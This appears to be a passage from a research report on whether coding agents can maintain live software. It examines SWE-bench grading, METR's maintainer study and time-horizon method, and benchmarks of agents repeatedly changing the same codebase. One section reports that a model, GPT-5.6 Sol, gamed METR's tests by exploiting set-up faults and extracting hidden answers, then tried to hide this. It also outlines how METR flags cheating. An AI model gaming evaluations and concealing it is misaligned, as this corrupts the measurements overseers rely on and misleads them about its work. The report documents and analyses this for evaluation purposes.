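Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who ran the projects' complete test suites on patches that had passed the benchmark. Some patches failed because they had introduced regressions that the projects' developers would have seen by running all their tests.

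Running every test would catch those cases, but not every wrong patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* gives an example from SymPy, where a coding tool called CodeStory produced a patch that passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers then generated an extra test that gave a point a complex coordinate, which SymPy should reject. SymPy raised an error with the human fix but not with CodeStory's patch.

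Brand and Denain point out that adding more tests of this sort can mean that only the original fix passes, which brings back the kind of unfair task OpenAI had tried to remove. Any fixed set of tests has to balance the risk of rejecting good patches against the risk of accepting bad ones.

An autonomous agent that ran the full test suite before every deployment would have caught the regressions Wang and colleagues found, but it might still have missed a fault like the one in SymPy, just as the ticket company's tests missed the date fault.

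### What maintainers thought of passing patches

In March 2026 METR published a study of whether these projects' maintainers would accept patches written by agents. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for running tests. Together they reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 of the 500 tasks. The agents used five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

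The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or an agent had written it. The old versions of the repositories could no longer run continuous integration, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests. It also asked them not to mark a patch down for lacking new tests. Both measures probably helped the agents.

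Reviewers disagree, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so they seem to have objected mostly to details.

METR used the 68% as its baseline, so an agent whose patches maintainers would accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50% (34 divided by 68). With this adjustment, agents scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for disagreement between reviewers.

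The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Each project had one or two reviewers, so some of that variation may be due to how strict each reviewer was. The result also held when METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer judged it more than 80% complete, so objections to minor details don't explain the gap. The repairs were small, and the human patches changed about 17 lines on average.

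Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions; breaking something else in the repository; and failing to fix the reported problem despite passing the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the reported problem. With Claude Opus 4, many outright failures became patches whose only fault was poor quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than that of the Anthropic models.

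Without a human reviewer, a patch that leaves the problem in place or breaks another feature does harm as soon as it goes live. Ugly code may still run correctly and only add technical debt, so the 24-point gap overstates how often the agents' patches would have failed immediately.

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after comments, as the Django developer did. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems and does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The lack of feedback is less of a limitation for judging autonomous maintenance, where no maintainer sends a patch back. The same agent or a second one could review the patch, but METR didn't test how much that would help.

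The study was also limited to a single scaffold and a quarter of the benchmark's repositories. Maintainers could have recognised human patches that were already part of their own project, which would make the 68% baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch the automated grader had rejected. Its own check supports this, since maintainers found a valid patch among the rejected ones for only 1 of 27 issues. But METR did not choose those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair rejections are more common among the hardest tasks.

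The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores 70% on Vals AI's leaderboard, compared with 97% for the current leader, so the finding that maintainers would reject half of passing patches may not hold for today's models. But there is no good evidence that the gap between grader and maintainer scores has closed. METR found that maintainer scores improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than grader scores. The difference was 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, among only the models that led the field at their release. METR treats the trend as weak evidence.

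The gap between passing the automated grader and satisfying maintainers matters a lot for any threshold based on test scores. METR roughly estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes on these tasks if success means passing the grader, and about 8 minutes if it means satisfying maintainers.

### The parts of the loop that are missing

All of this concerns the quality of a patch, but an agent that keeps software running also has to do several things that SWE-bench Verified doesn't require.

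An agent maintaining software on its own has to notice faults itself, but in every SWE-bench Verified task someone else has already found the fault and described it. The bug Grosse reported caused no crash and would have set off no alarm, and he supplied most of the solution. Brand and Denain reply to critics of such hints that good bug reports often suggest a fix. That is true of open-source projects with helpful users, but an agent alone with a server has no such users.

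An agent maintaining software also has to decide which problems need fixing. Every task in SWE-bench Verified is a problem that a project chose to fix and did fix. The agent never receives a duplicate report, a complaint about something that works as intended, or two urgent faults at once. In the scikit-learn task, the maintainers did have to choose between making the ignored option work and removing it. OpenAI rightly used this task as an example of an unfair one, but screening out ambiguous issues also removes much of the need for judgement. An agent that patches whatever it is given can get a perfect score, but it would make many unnecessary changes to a live system.

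An agent may write and run its own tests during SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark doesn't grade them, so leaving none behind doesn't lower the agent's score. If the agent had to maintain the system for months, those tests would be its main protection against breaking the same thing twice.

SWE-bench Verified doesn't test deployment, verification after release, or rollback. The task ends when the grading program has run its tests. No users depend on the patched version, and the agent doesn't have to release it without interrupting service or monitor it afterward. Django's stricter username check was a safe change by most standards, but a site that already had a username containing a line break might have run into trouble after the update, and only someone watching the live site would have found out.

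Finally, SWE-bench Verified doesn't test whether an agent can build on its own earlier changes. Each task starts from a fresh copy of code that people wrote, so nothing the agent did in one task affects the next. A clumsy patch that passes earns the same credit as a good one, because no later task depends on it. In maintenance sequences, the agent's changes do carry over to later tasks.

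## What do long coding tasks and time horizons say about maintenance?

An experienced engineer could finish most SWE-bench Verified tasks within an hour, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an agent can complete a longer job. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure that. News reports put the leading models' time horizon at about a working week by November 2026. This figure describes how hard a single task can be before an agent starts to fail at it, not how long an agent can maintain software unattended.

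### How METR measures a time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) proposed the time-horizon measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. Measuring tasks by how long they take people let them compare weak and strong models on one scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that GPT-2 could only do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours.

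METR first times how long people take to finish each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary average is. If one programmer needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.

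The people METR times on its tasks start each one without knowing the project. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

Next come the models. METR puts each model in a scaffold, fixes any trivial problems on a small practice set, and then runs the agent six times on every task in a larger set. A program grades the results. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is:

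P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from ten hours to twenty. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P is 0.8.

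METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a k of about 0.58, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length. The curve then predicts that the model would succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks, 40% of tasks that take a little under ten hours, and 22% of tasks that take 40 hours.

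On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate across a set of tasks therefore does not mean a 50% chance on each one. This matters for an agent that has nobody to ask for help, because retrying helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends working on them. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. An agent may therefore finish a task that takes a person a week in much less time.

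### How the older tasks ran out

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human completion times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. When it lacks reliable human times, METR relies on experts' estimates or on how long a task took someone during quality checks.

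Even the larger set was soon too easy. METR needs failures as well as successes to fit the curve, because only failures put an upper limit on the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result to about 8 or 20 hours. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less and that METR had to build much longer ones. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

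The choice of tasks also affects how fast AI appears to improve. The original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the older tasks and 89 days on the newer ones. Switching to the newer tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

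The test platform made less difference. METR ran the old tasks on two platforms. o3's horizon was 94 minutes on one and 78 on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 on the first and 164 on the second. Both differences fell within METR's wide confidence intervals. But when METR compared scores task by task, o3 and GPT-4o did better on the older platform by a small but statistically significant margin. METR suspects that the scaffold there slightly improved their performance.

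### Scoring a model that cheats

Cheating was a worse problem than the shortage of long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in METR's tests than any other publicly tested model. It exploited faults in the test set-up, extracted answers it was not supposed to see, and then tried to hide what it had done.

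METR looks for cheating in every evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review them before METR changes a score. Reviewers can determine whether a model cheated, but not what it would have achieved without cheating. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts. METR considered none of these values a reliable measure of the model's ability, though it believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

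If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, the rule for scoring cheating would have decided whether GPT-5.6 Sol crossed it. Counting a cheated run as a failure seems right for judging whether someone could rely on the agent, because a repair that only satisfies the checks leaves the service broken. It is less suitable for a safety threshold, because the model may have been able to solve the task without cheating and found an easier way. The low figure is therefore not good evidence that the model is below the threshold.

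### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which presents evidence from public models on abilities that could speed up AI research.

METR has added tasks that would take people far longer than its old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Growth on the checkable tasks was still exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

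These press figures fit the earlier measurements. If a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI began to release Astra. Both figures come from METR's measurements, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Naam also mentions, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who inferred from Anthropic's internal capability index that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

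The table below uses METR's January estimates for models up to Claude Opus 4.5. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, so its current values for those models differ somewhat.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
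| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Only five of the 228 tasks were this long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | Depends on how METR scores cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | Rounded press figure, from the November update |

Adding longer tasks eases the shortage at the top of the scale but makes it harder to know how long each task takes. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, since it pays a minimum of $50 an hour, and he doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part. Researchers can estimate task lengths instead, but any error in the estimates makes the time horizon wrong too. If tasks estimated at a week actually take a skilled person three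 days, a model that solves half of them has a time horizon of three days, not a week.

### Weaker results on judgment

The November update also included work that no program can grade. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful. That is a demanding standard, and its article doesn't describe how close the best attempts came. In another exercise, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

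One explanation is that developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed and so works best where a computer can check success immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to show. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the models' difficulties with open-ended work.

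Maintenance involves both kinds of work. The ticket company's tests can check a patch in seconds, but no test can settle whether to restore sales immediately by going back to a library with a security hole, or whether a small rise in failed payments is worth investigating. The consequences of such a choice may take months to appear. METR's result is only indirect evidence that agents would choose badly here, because philosophy essays are very different from server alerts. It is still a good reason not to assume that the coding horizon applies to these decisions.

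### Two re-analyses of the data

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the logistic curve's assumption that a task gets steadily harder for an AI as the logarithm of the human time rises. He analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with item-response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty from who gets it right. The assumption held fairly well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took humans longer were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

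GPT-4 was near the bottom of this easy stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it, so horizons probably exaggerate the progress between them. Some of the faster growth that METR measured from 2024 on may have the same cause. The objection is weaker for later models, whose horizons are all well above 30 minutes.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human completion times instead. METR treats each time as exact, even when it is based on a few attempts or an estimate, and ignores the people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler, a blogger who had AI write nearly all the code for the analysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were more sensitive. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people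 would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

For a horizon of 40 hours, an error of that size would mean a true value anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, this changes the date on which models cross a given threshold by only a little over four months. It would be more worrying if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

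### Why a week-long task is not a week of maintenance

If Astra's time horizon is a working week and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, roughly 17 months after Astra, in early 2028. That would not show that agents could look after a system for six months, because METR's tasks differ from maintenance in ways that longer tasks don't remove.

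Lee describes an eight-hour task from METR's set in which the agent has to speed up a Python tool for testing trades by writing special code for graphics processors, without breaking anything the tool already does. This is perfective maintenance by the standard definition. However, the agent is told at the start what is wanted, its environment contains everything it needs, and a program checks at the end whether it succeeded. ProgramBench is even less like maintenance, because its tasks start from scratch, with no existing system to preserve.

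The ticket company's agent would begin with no task, and its work would have no end point. Lee makes a similar point about ordinary workplaces, where it is sometimes unclear what needs doing and goals change along the way. METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions to compare people and agents fairly, and it warns that most jobs don't consist of such tasks.

METR's tasks are also more forgiving than maintenance. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. Few of the tasks penalize mistakes, few require careful use of a limited resource, and none involves other agents. A maintainer faces all three conditions: a bad database change can destroy a day's orders, the server budget is limited, and developers of the libraries the software depends on keep releasing updates whether or not the agent is ready. Witkin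 concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That is too strong if he means the tasks have no bearing on real engineering, but his objection is sound against interpreting a time horizon as how long an agent can operate independently.

METR's definition of a task matters even more. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Suppose the ticket company has one fault a week for six months, each unrelated to the others, and each would take a skilled person two hours to fix. By METR's definition, those 52 hours of work are a two-hour task done 26 times.

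An agent might therefore not need a long horizon to keep a simple service running, but it would need to notice each fault and repair nearly all of them correctly. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliable performance. The reliability needed to run a service unattended has to be calculated separately. The horizon matters most for the hardest fault the system is likely to have. If a corrupted database would take a person 30 hours to repair, an agent with a three-hour horizon will probably fail to keep the service running, however well it has handled smaller faults.

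An agent's time horizon for running services may also differ from its horizon for writing code. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Figures from inside AI companies are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, and Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for Google's internal work and 16 for OpenAI's.

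### Debugging within long tasks

A defender of time horizons can reply that long tasks already include much of what maintainers do. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that the agent can only understand if it knows what it has already tried. A week of such work always involves mistakes, so an agent that finishes has presumably noticed its errors, traced their causes and undone some of its changes.

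This is a good argument for the middle of the maintenance loop, because diagnosing, patching and testing are the same activities whether or not the system is live. The agents in METR's 2023 replication tests failed to recover from unexpected difficulties. The rise in time horizons from minutes to many hours is strong evidence that agents have become much better at this.

The argument also applies to services whose faults are connected. If a hasty repair in March causes a failure in April, the two are part of one long problem, and an agent that remembers what it did in March has an advantage. Maintaining an old, tangled system may therefore be more like METR's long tasks than fixing the 26 unrelated faults is.

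But the agent in a long task mostly recovers from mistakes it has just made, in an environment where mistakes do little harm. It has a recent record of its own actions and can usually try something else. On a live service, the cause of a failure may be a change somebody else made months ago, and the first attempt at a repair may do irreversible damage.

A short time horizon is stronger evidence that an agent can't maintain software than a long one is that it can. If an agent usually fails at ten hours of debugging in a quiet test environment, it is unlikely to cope with an equally difficult fault on a live service, where it would have to find the fault first. Usually succeeding at such debugging meets one of the harder requirements for maintenance, but the agent may still miss an alert that something has gone wrong.

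## What happens when an agent keeps changing the same codebase?

Coding agents do worse when they build on their own earlier changes than when they start each task from code that people wrote. Researchers have measured this with sequences of maintenance tasks. Unlike tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each task in a sequence starts from the code the agent left after the previous one, including its mistakes.

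Earlier changes to a codebase can cause problems for later ones in two ways. They may be wrong, leaving bugs in the program when the next task begins. They may also pass every test but add technical debt, tangling the code so that the next change is harder to make. The difference matters when an agent works alone, because good tests can expose bugs but do little about tangled code.

### Sequences taken from real projects

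Chen and colleagues built the 100 tasks of SWE-CI from the histories of 68 Python projects. Each task uses two versions of a project, on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) apart. The agents have up to 20 rounds to get from the earlier version to the later one. In each round, an "architect" agent looks at which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent then changes the code to meet them. The same model normally plays both roles.

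The formula for the final score, called EvoScore, over N rounds is:

e = (γ·a₁ + γ²·a₂ + … + γᴺ·a_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

Here a₁ is the score for the first round, a₂ for the second and so on, and γ sets how much more the later rounds count. Suppose one agent scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three rounds, and another scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If γ is 1, both have an overall score of 0.4. If γ is 2, the agent that improved gets 0.49 and the one that declined gets 0.31.

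Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Most got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression, and only two Claude Opus models managed more than half. This is a strict measure, since a single broken test counts even if the agent repairs it in the next round. For 12 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds, though for 11 models later regressions tended to break fewer tests. Chen and colleagues suspect that models deal with the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company.

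*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark originally called EvoClaw, uses larger steps. It groups the commits of seven projects in five programming languages into 98 milestones, each adding a coherent piece of functionality. A milestone changes 27 files on average. Some milestones depend on others, and the agent receives each one only after submitting the ones before it.

The score for a milestone combines two measures. Recall is the share of the milestone's new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests the agent fixed with the ones it broke:

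precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 38.03%. Gemini 3 Pro passed every test on the largest share of milestones, 13.37%.

Agents scored above 80% when Deng and colleagues gave them these same milestones one at a time, each starting from the developers' code, so the milestones are not too hard in themselves. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% on the sequence. The main reason for the gap is probably the code the agent inherits, but in the sequence the agent also works through a very long session, and its scaffold has to summarise or discard older parts of the record.

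The agents remained able to add features. Their recall, summed over the sequence, kept growing at an almost steady rate, but summed precision nearly stopped growing because precision in the later milestones was so low. Deng and colleagues followed each test that Claude Opus 4.6 broke until the agent repaired it or the run ended, and found that failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the total. According to the AI reviewer they used to classify the causes, about 57% of these failures came from faulty logic in the right place, rather than from missing pieces or unnecessary changes.

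A score can be low even when most of the program still works. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that got all 17 new tests to pass but broke 17 of the old ones (less than 0.3%) would have a precision of about 51%.

*SWE-CHAIN* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when agents upgraded Python packages from one published release to the next. The benchmark has 155 upgrades from nine packages, arranged in 12 chains of 10 to 17 upgrades each. On average, agents passed 44.8% of the tests for new behaviour, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 60.8%. At the end of the chains, however, an average of 86.6% of all tests passed. The packages mostly still worked, but they had fallen well behind the human-written versions.

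Lam and colleagues also show that regressions can depend heavily on the instructions. On a chain of pytest releases, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 either a bare description of each problem or one that also stated the expected behaviour and the constraints. The fuller description raised the share of new tests passed only from 62.6% to 66.1%. But precision, which here too is roughly the share of fixed tests among those fixed or broken, rose from 7.8% to 88.1%. The agent could evidently make the changes either way, and mainly needed to know what to leave alone. An agent maintaining a system by itself would have to work that out from the code, the tests and users' behaviour.

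SWE-CI and SWE-Chain don't include comparison runs that start from the developers' code, so an agent may do badly on a later task simply because the task is harder. SWE-Milestone includes such a comparison, but its scores don't separate the effect of incorrect code from the effect of tangled code.

### Wrong code or tangled code?

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, set out to separate the two. (They are a different group from the Pan and colleagues who studied self-replication.) Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode contains three changes by the project's developers, in their original order.

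An agent does the second and third tasks of each episode twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The instruction, model and hidden tests are the same both times, so a consistent difference in results must come from the inherited code. The researchers first replayed the developers' changes to check that each one kept all the earlier tests passing, except a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's code caused the failure.

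One episode comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads diffs, which list the lines that a change adds and removes. The first task is to add a helper that accepts a diff as text instead of a file. The developer wrapped the text so that the library could read it line by line like a file, with the line break at the end of each line intact. The agent, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used a command that splits text into lines and removes the line breaks. The hidden tests failed, but the agent couldn't see them and moved on.

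The second task is to let the library's main object accept text directly. When the agent started from the developer's version, it wrapped the text as the developer had and passed. When it started from its own version, it copied the line-splitting from the helper it had written and failed. It also didn't fix the original helper, so the library had the same fault in two places.

Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs on second and third tasks. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model showed a drop. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the loss. The gap grew from 4.0 points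 on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

The loss was larger when success also required every earlier test to pass. By that standard, agents succeeded on 33.6% of tasks when they started from the developers' code and 19.6% when they started from their own, a difference of 14.0 percentage points. No combination stayed fully correct through all three tasks in more than 24% of its episodes.

To find the cause, Pan and colleagues split the pairs by whether the agent's code was failing earlier tests before the new task began.

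| Code the agent had left behind | Pairs of runs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes earlier tests, and the next task is not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

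The disadvantage disappears when the inherited code passes all the earlier tests. The confidence interval for the last row runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, so any remaining disadvantage on these tasks is probably small. The effort agents spent also suggests this, since tangled code should have made them work harder. Where both runs succeeded, agents used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on their own code, which is within the margin of error.

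The 1.9% in the table is not a fair measure of whether agents can repair inherited faults, because to succeed in those cases an agent had to fix something nobody had mentioned, without access to the tests that would have revealed it. The success rate on the new task alone is a better measure of the harm, and in those cases it was 7.6 points lower when the agent started from its own code. The gap was still 4.4 points when the researchers counted as failures only code that ran but behaved incorrectly, which excludes cases where the agent failed only because it chose a different name from the one the tests expected.

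Many of the inherited failures also came from tasks the agent had never done correctly, rather than from working features it later broke. Averaged over the ten combinations, agents passed the first task's tests in only about 43% of episodes, so more than half of the second tasks started from faulty code. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents rerun all earlier tests before they finish a task. Rerunning tests would catch regressions, but it would have helped with the diff library only if someone who understood the input format had written the test. An agent that writes its own tests can build the same misunderstanding into them.

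The 647 cases with clean code were easier than the rest. Agents solved 54.3% of them when they started from the developers' code, compared with 23.7% of the others. The finding that agents' code is as good a starting point as developers' code therefore applies mainly to easier tasks.

Even clean code can cause trouble later, as happened in another published episode with parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules for recurring jobs. The first task was to make it run on Python 3, which had dropped some names that the old code used. The developer defined replacements once for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the places the task touched. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. But the project's developers later added code that relied on the shared definitions, which the agent's version lacked. The third task was to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays,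 and the agent's version failed 8 of the 10 tests because of the missing names. It is not clear how the developers' later code got into the agent's version, since the study's method generally leaves out the commits between selected tasks.

### Signs of decay in agents' code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to worry about code structure. Agents start with an empty folder, write a program and then extend it several times. The 36 problems have 196 checkpoints in total, and each checkpoint describes what the program should do but not how to organise it.

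In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add two more languages, searches based on the grammar of the code, automatic corrections and then three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it, while one that keeps the language-specific parts separate can add new languages easily.

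The researchers measure how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few large functions (named blocks of code that do one job). They call this erosion. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every decision the code makes. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 30 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 300 and the small ones have a combined mass of 120, so erosion is 300/420, or about 0.71. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and most produced code with an average erosion close to that.

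Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose during 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and it deteriorated faster. Telling agents to write clean code improved their initial code but didn't slow its decline. It also raised costs by 12.1% on average and slightly reduced the number of correct solutions.

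No agent completed a whole problem. The best model in the original study, GPT 5.5, passed all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of checkpoints (29). On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, which includes newer models, the best result in November 2026 was 16.33% (32 checkpoints), from GPT-6 Astra. That is a small gain for a model that reportedly finishes week-long tasks.

Some of this is due to strict grading. One failed test at the second checkpoint counts against every later checkpoint until the agent fixes the fault, and agents have to guess many edge cases from the description alone. If only the tests for a checkpoint's main functions count, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 74%.

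The newer models' code is not consistently better organised. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote code that was half as verbose as GPT 5.5's (0.158 against 0.319) but slightly more eroded (0.559 against 0.494). Erosion was much lower at higher effort settings, at 0.559 compared with 0.701 at medium effort for Astra, and 0.495 compared with 0.700 for Claude Opus 5.5. The effort setting may therefore matter about as much as the choice of model.

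### How both findings could be true

Orlanski and colleagues show that agents' code gets messier, while Pan and colleagues find that agents have no trouble building on their own code as long as it works. These results conflict only if messy code makes the next task harder, which SlopCodeBench doesn't test. Its pass rates fall as a program grows, but no agent attempts the same checkpoint starting from tidier code, so the cause may be that later checkpoints are harder.

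The most plausible explanation is that tangled code takes time to do harm. In SWE-Maintain, an agent inherits at most two of its own changes, in a project that people designed, whereas in SlopCodeBench the agent wrote the entire program. The SWE-Maintain changes are also small, since the developers' versions had a median of 17 lines. Lehman's law of increasing complexity concerns systems that people have changed for years, so two small patches are unlikely to be enough to show the effect.

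The usual measures of structure may also matter less to agents than to people. A person struggles to keep a 300-line function in mind, but a language model can read it all at once. Chen and colleagues found that even the successful solutions of all 20 models usually scored worse than the developers' code on a standard maintainability index, although 15 of the models followed formatting conventions better. Pan and colleagues looked at six properties of agents' earlier changes, including size and complexity, and none predicted failure on the next task. But they had only 36 such failures to analyse. They also found that simpler code was associated with more cases in which the agent succeeded only when it started from its own version, which weakly suggests that complexity does matter.

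Finally, tangled code may cause the test failures. If an agent has put most of a program's decisions into one function, changing that function could easily break something else. The next task would then start with failing tests, and Pan and colleagues would count it as inherited failure rather than technical debt. This is very unlikely on the second task of an episode, when developers have written almost all the code, but it could become common in a long sequence.

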